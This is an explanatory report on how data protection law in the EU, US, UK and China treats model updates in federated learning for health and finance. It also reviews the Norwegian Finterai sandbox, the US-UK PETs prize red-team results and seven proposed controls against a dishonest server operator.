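By late October 2026, the EU had not adopted any change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would add three sentences to the definition (Millendorf, *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*). In substance, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

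The EDPB and EDPS objected to the change in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). MLex reported that they said it would "narrow the concept of personal data". The Commission argued that the change only wrote recent case law into the regulation.

National governments sided with the regulators on this point. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament, where the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*).

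The Commission's version would help an independent operator that could recover rows but could not link them to people. It would make little difference to an insurer that hosts the server and can match the rows to its own customers.

### The European Health Data Space

A separate regulation, the European Health Data Space, will govern much of the reuse of health records for research, policy and product development. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its rules on this "secondary use" apply from 26 March 2029 for most types of data, including electronic health records, and from 26 March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data.

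Researchers and companies will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. They will work inside a secure computing environment on data that is normally anonymised, or coded if the project needs it. Patients can opt out. The regulation forbids using the data to refuse someone insurance or credit, or to raise their premiums, so an insurer could not use a permit to train a model for pricing individual policies.

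Permit holders may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment. A project could train a model across several countries' environments and export only the updates, but the access bodies would first have to decide whether those updates were anonymous. A plain update from a small hospital would probably not be anonymous. Very small businesses, which would include many clinics, are generally exempt from supplying data unless national law says otherwise.

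### The United States

US health privacy law focuses more on identifiers. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) rules apply to healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors, and allow two ways to de-identify a record. A hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, full dates and most small geographic areas, provided it has no actual knowledge that someone could still identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the patient is very small.

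The row for the 62-year-old contains none of the 18 identifiers, since the rule permits ages below 90 and does not list length of stay. A hospital could probably treat the row as de-identified, and HIPAA would then not restrict an update computed from such rows. Published attacks on gradients would not automatically change this, because the US health department has said that knowing about re-identification studies does not in itself amount to actual knowledge. In the EU, the same row from a small clinic could well be personal data.

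A very rare diagnosis might still count as a unique characteristic, which is one of the 18 types of identifier. If the table includes admission dates or full postcodes, the hospital would need an expert's determination, a contract with the server's operator as its "business associate", or another permission under the rules. An expert would have good reason to test inversion attacks, because the operator is the expected recipient.

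Banks and insurers fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which limits how they share customers' nonpublic personal information. The federal rules don't cover aggregate information or data stripped of identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. They also let institutions share identifiable information to prevent fraud without letting customers opt out. A shared fraud model therefore faces fewer restrictions than a shared marketing model, even if its updates reveal personal information. State laws may add other duties.

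### The United Kingdom and China

The UK kept the GDPR's basic definition of personal data after leaving the EU. In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) presents federated learning as a way to minimise data sharing, warns that updates can leak information about the training data, and recommends combining it with techniques such as secure computation or differential privacy.

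The ICO assesses anonymisation by considering whether a "motivated intruder", a determined and reasonably competent person, could identify someone. In the basic version of the test, the intruder has no specialist skills and might struggle to invert a gradient. But a server operator employs people who understand the model, so a consortium that tested only against an unskilled intruder would miss its most likely attacker.

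China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) excludes anonymised information, defined as information that cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored to its original state. Gradient inversion is an attempt at such restoration, so a plain update from a small clinic would have difficulty meeting the definition. The law classes both medical data and financial accounts as sensitive, whereas the GDPR's special categories omit financial accounts. It requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes sensitive information or provides personal information to another organisation. Whether an update is personal information therefore matters about as much for a bank in China as for a hospital.

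## What controls have been proposed or tried for shared training in finance and health?

Data protection law leaves each consortium to work out whether its updates are safe and how to make them safer. The best-documented attempts are a Norwegian project on money laundering and a US-UK competition in which teams of attackers tried to break privacy-protecting systems.

### Finterai and the Norwegian sandbox

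Banks must look for money laundering, but each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn what sets them apart. Its monitoring system therefore flags many innocent payments, which staff have to check. Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, proposed that banks use federated learning to train a better system together.

According to Finanstilsynet (2022), Norway's financial supervisor, the country's data protection authority admitted Finterai to its regulatory sandbox in November 2021. In the sandbox, a regulator and a company work through legal questions together. Finanstilsynet took part in the discussions of financial law. The conclusions are advice and do not count as approval.

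The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Finterai* describes the banks as the controllers and Finterai as probably their processor, because it would monitor the models for weaknesses and make sure they contain no personal data. The Authority left this partly open, pending a fuller assessment of the facts. One drawback is that the company supplying the system also checks it for leaks, so a bank that doubted Finterai would need its own tests.

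The second conclusion concerns data minimisation, the rule that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to know more about riskier customers, so a bank with low-risk customers holds fewer fields. Training a joint model is easiest if every bank has the same fields. If the model used the source of a customer's wealth, for example, a small savings bank might have to start asking for it just to take part. Federated learning could therefore lead banks to hold more personal data, even if nobody attacked an update. The Authority did not rule out a common set of fields, but said banks should be able to put off collecting data until they know they will use it.

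On security, the Authority noted that the method reduces data sharing but is new and relies heavily on cloud services. It judged the risk of someone reconstructing personal data from a trained model to be "low but also difficult to evaluate", and that difficulty makes the "low" rating less certain. The project also began before Vero and colleagues published TabLeak and before most of the exact reconstruction attacks on tabular data.

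### What Norwegian banks may share directly

Finterai's case for federated learning rests on banks being unable to share customer data. In a later sandbox project, Eika Gruppen, an alliance of nearly 50 local savings banks, and the consultancy KPMG worked with both Norwegian regulators to examine how far that is true. They found that the law allows some sharing, but not much, and published their findings in February 2026 as KPMG's *Sandkasserapport*. The table follows the English summary in the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts*.

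| Stage of the work | What banks may share under current law |
|---|---|
| Detection, before any bank has flagged the customer | Very little, because sharing would generally fail the test of necessity |
| Investigation, after a flag | Information necessary for the investigation |
| Assessing how risky a customer is | Limited information, mainly where a bank suspects fraud |

Eika and KPMG think banks could replace today's manual exchanges at the investigation stage with a more secure and traceable system. But a joint model like the one Finterai proposed belongs to the detection stage, where the law is strictest.

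Eika and KPMG studied the sharing of customer data, not model updates, so their findings do not rule out federated learning. But the Authority points out that data protection law cannot permit sharing that bank confidentiality rules forbid. If a model update revealed a customer's transactions, a bank might therefore breach its duty of confidentiality as well as the GDPR.

A proposed change to Norway's Financial Institutions Act would allow more sharing, in part by dropping the conditions that a bank's board must approve the sharing and that it must be a special case. KPMG considers such changes decisive for more effective work against financial crime.

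### The US-UK prize challenges

Between July 2022 and March 2023, the US and UK governments ran parallel competitions for privacy-preserving federated learning, with a combined prize fund of $1.6 million. NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies) describes the competitions' two tasks.

In the financial crime task, teams had to detect anomalous payments by combining a payment network's transactions with account data held by banks. Swift created the synthetic data with BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and MOSTLY AI, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. One entrant, Visa Research, observed that the only extra field the banks held was a flag marking each account as normal or abnormal.

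In the pandemic task, teams predicted each person's risk of infection in a simulated Virginia. Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* describes a population of over 7 million people and their daily contacts over nine weeks. The US competition received seven complete entries for the financial task and four for the pandemic task, and seven of the 11 went on to face attackers. All the top teams used differential privacy, and most added cryptography.

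The attackers, or red teams, had the designers' papers from November 2022 and two and a half weeks in February 2023 to attack the working systems. According to DrivenData's *Problem Description*, they received the source code, the trained models and every message between clients and server. A curious server operator would have much the same material and far more time.

A team from ETH Zurich that included Vero, Balunović and Dimitrov of the TabLeak paper won the US red-team prize. On the financial task, they found attacks that revealed the banks' account flag with near-perfect accuracy and carried over from one entry to another. The flag is arguably the most sensitive field in the task, because it records a bank's doubts about a customer. But NIST does not say how common abnormal accounts were, so it is unclear how much better than guessing the attacks did.

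The team's main finding on the pandemic task was that the entries were not very useful, because they did no better than models that each site trained alone, which gave more privacy.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs*, wrote that their team had managed "to significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". They may not have recovered records from every system, since they also counted poor trade-offs between privacy and accuracy as problems. Some systems were fairly secure only because their predictions were close to random. A non-disclosure agreement prevents them from giving details.

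Many of the faults came from how teams had assembled their systems. Dekoninck and Dimitrov were surprised by how many designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties interact. Michael Fenton of Trūata, the company that won the UK red-team prize, reports "small but critical flaws" in most of the solutions his team saw. In NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, he blames the habit of adding privacy to existing systems to save time and money. A consortium cannot assume it is safe just because its supplier uses differential privacy or encryption.

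The NSF, the US science funding agency that co-sponsored the competition, said the winning solutions made better predictions "without exposing any sensitive data" and that resilience to the attacks determined the final winners. Dekoninck and Dimitrov do not name the systems they attacked, so it is hard to tell how well the NSF's description fits the winners. The competition also left out the difficulties of real data held in several countries, as NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* acknowledges.

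### Seven proposed controls

Regulators, researchers and health networks have proposed controls beyond the choice of algorithm. The table gives an assessment of how well each one would protect against a server operator who breaks the rules.

| Control | Who enforces it | Does it bind a server operator who lies? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent server operator | The members, when they choose the operator | No, but an outsider may have less use for the records |
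| Contract forbidding reconstruction | Courts and regulators, once someone discovers a breach | No |
| Attack tests before launch | The members or an outside auditor | Only if clients also check the models they receive afterwards |
| Stated privacy budget | Each client | Yes, if the client adds the noise and stops when the budget runs out |
| Limits on small sites and rare values | Each client, before training | Partly, because nobody can recover a record that the client left out |
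| Logging | Whoever keeps the log | Only if the clients keep logs of their own |
| Release checks on the final model | The members, before they share the model | No, because the operator has already received the updates |

#### Who runs the server

*Federated learning frameworks*, a paper on biomedical research, notes that either a participant or an independent body can host the server. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute, uses a central hub, and each hospital keeps its data on its own node. To help researchers find data, the hub receives table names, record counts and date ranges, but no patient records. A researcher in Vancouver who wants to use data in Montreal and Toronto needs approval from each hospital.

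The Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* states that a federated design cannot guarantee privacy by itself, since even metadata or a model may reveal sensitive information. An independent host mainly removes the conflict of interest that arises when an insurer receives updates about people it insures, but it does not make it harder to reconstruct training data from those updates.

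#### Contracts

Boutros recommends a written "Federation Agreement" before training starts. It would set out each member's legal role, who may see the code and models, what happens when a patient withdraws consent or a hospital leaves, and how members report incidents. Members should also decide whether to allow research that tries to identify people in the network. The agreement could also ban reconstructing training data.

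A contractual ban on reconstructing records from model updates gives an honest company a reason to restrain its staff and gives members grounds to sue. But members could not detect an operator doing this on a separate computer, and the contract does not bind intruders. These limits are consistent with the EDPB's view that a contract can only supplement technical protection.

#### Attack tests

Boutros advises consortia to try to reconstruct protected fields before they open the system to more researchers, and to repeat security tests regularly. Boutros suggests they ask, among other questions, whether a bad actor who could send models into the system could use them to retrieve identifiable data. This question covers attacks by a malicious server, which many tests leave out.

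The ICO mentored British teams in the prize challenges and drew similar lessons in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It wants organisations to assess four kinds of attacker: those who observe gradients, follow changes in the model over time, see a single client's update, or manipulate the model.

NIST similarly advises designers to identify the most important risks in their own setting and to cover every ability an attacker would need to exploit them. NIST is also building a testbed, starting with genomic data, to measure the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A July 2026 presentation listed the testbed as still in development (NIST, 2026).

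None of these proposals sets a pass mark. For tables, a useful test would include attacks designed for tables, use the smallest member's records and compare the results with guessing. Dekoninck and Dimitrov argue that general-purpose attacks such as TabLeak should be part of any standard evaluation. The testers should also be independent. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* barred anyone linked to an active design team from joining a red team. Finterai's banks would not have had that separation if they had relied on Finterai to check the models.

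Testing takes a lot of work because most systems are custom-built. Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics told NIST that every component needs its own test in every new system, and that red teaming a federated system is harder than designing it. A test covers only the version the testers saw, and a dishonest operator could send out an altered model afterward.

#### A stated privacy budget

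Boutros recommends that each site document its privacy budget and expected loss of accuracy, so that noise does not ruin the model for poorer sites. The ICO warns organisations not to assume that differential privacy makes a model's output anonymous, because anonymity depends on the amount of noise.

NIST's 2025 test on plant genes included two noisy settings, one with a privacy budget of 200, labelled "low privacy", and one with a budget of 10, labelled "high privacy" (Mitchell 2025). The attack that Bertoli describes failed against the heavier noise, but a budget of 10 still lets an attacker's belief that a record is in the data rise from 50% to 99.995%. Even the "high privacy" setting therefore guarantees almost nothing, and the test gives little evidence about better attacks. A consortium should therefore publish both its budget and its test results.

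If the server's operator supplies the software that adds the noise, the clients have to inspect it first.

#### Small sites and rare values

Studies that share summary statistics can leak individual counts, and Boutros notes that sites can reduce this risk by removing rare cases first. Some health networks also set a minimum number of patients for an analysis. Sites can apply either rule before they share anything, so neither depends on the operator's honesty, though a minimum does little against a malicious operator.

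Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, points out that minimum dataset sizes affect which datasets can take part, especially for rare diseases. The atomCAT centres had about 100 patients each, so a minimum of 200 would exclude an average-sized centre from the kind of project that most needs federation. Removing rare diagnoses would remove the records of the patients the project is meant to help.

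#### Logging

Boutros recommends audit trails and regular reviews of every job that outsiders run on a hospital's system, to check that each job matches the project's description. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review, also lists authentication and logging among the requirements for a robust system.

Logs kept by the hospitals are more useful than the operator's own log, which is weak evidence against the operator. Boutros also suggests labelling versions with checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. If each hospital recorded a checksum of every model it received, comparing them would easily show whether the models matched. The hospitals could also keep copies of the models for an investigator to examine.

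#### Release checks

A finished model can also leak data, as the ICO notes, so members can test it with their own attacks before they share it. Finterai was to do similar testing for its banks. Boutros adds a plan for problems found later, which includes restoring an earlier version and removing a patient's influence from the model. Restoring an earlier version cannot recall copies that other organisations have already downloaded, so the checks are most useful before release.

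### Could strict requirements make matters worse?

Strict requirements could lead institutions to pool their records instead, or to stop collaborating. A hospital has less reason to choose federated learning if sending an update takes much the same paperwork as sending its records, and if it must also add noise and run attack tests.

Some evidence suggests that cost is a barrier. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024) reports that organisations often struggle to explain the costs and benefits of privacy technologies, which makes it hard to build a business case. Fenton says the best design may mean starting from scratch, which can be prohibitively expensive. The Swedish heart failure pilot, IMY's first regulatory sandbox, also ended without an extension.

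Brauneck and colleagues argue that applying data protection law strictly shrinks training datasets, makes models worse and can keep research findings out of clinical practice, according to The Living Library's summary of their paper, *Federated machine learning in data-protection-compliant research*. They see federated learning as a way around this problem. The EDPS warns about updates, but it also credits the method with reducing the sharing of personal data and giving each institution clearer oversight of how others use its data.

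Norwegian banks now seem to be moving towards more direct data sharing. A parallel sandbox project, described in *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet* (2026), recommends that the banks start sharing data manually as soon as possible, set up a central hub, and perhaps develop joint detection later. This does not show that strict rules on federated learning caused the shift. The hub needs further legal clarification, and the proposed change in the law would make direct sharing easier.

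Pooling records can be the better choice. Boutros advises consortia to check first whether federated learning will improve the model. If each hospital has seen a complication only once or twice, a model trained on pooled records may learn more about it. Pooling also makes it easier to find differences in how hospitals record their data. However, a thief who copies the central database gets every record without needing an inversion attack.

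Contracts, logs at each hospital, smaller models and fewer columns are unlikely to drive institutions away from shared training, because they are much less of a burden than a full attack test or enough noise to protect a small dataset. A large bank with millions of customers can spread the cost of testing and loses little accuracy to noise. A clinic with 50 patients has neither advantage, and its records are the most exposed. Sending coded records once to a well-guarded research environment may be safer for its patients than sending unprotected model updates to a software vendor for years. The patients would lose little if the rules pushed the clinic toward the first option.
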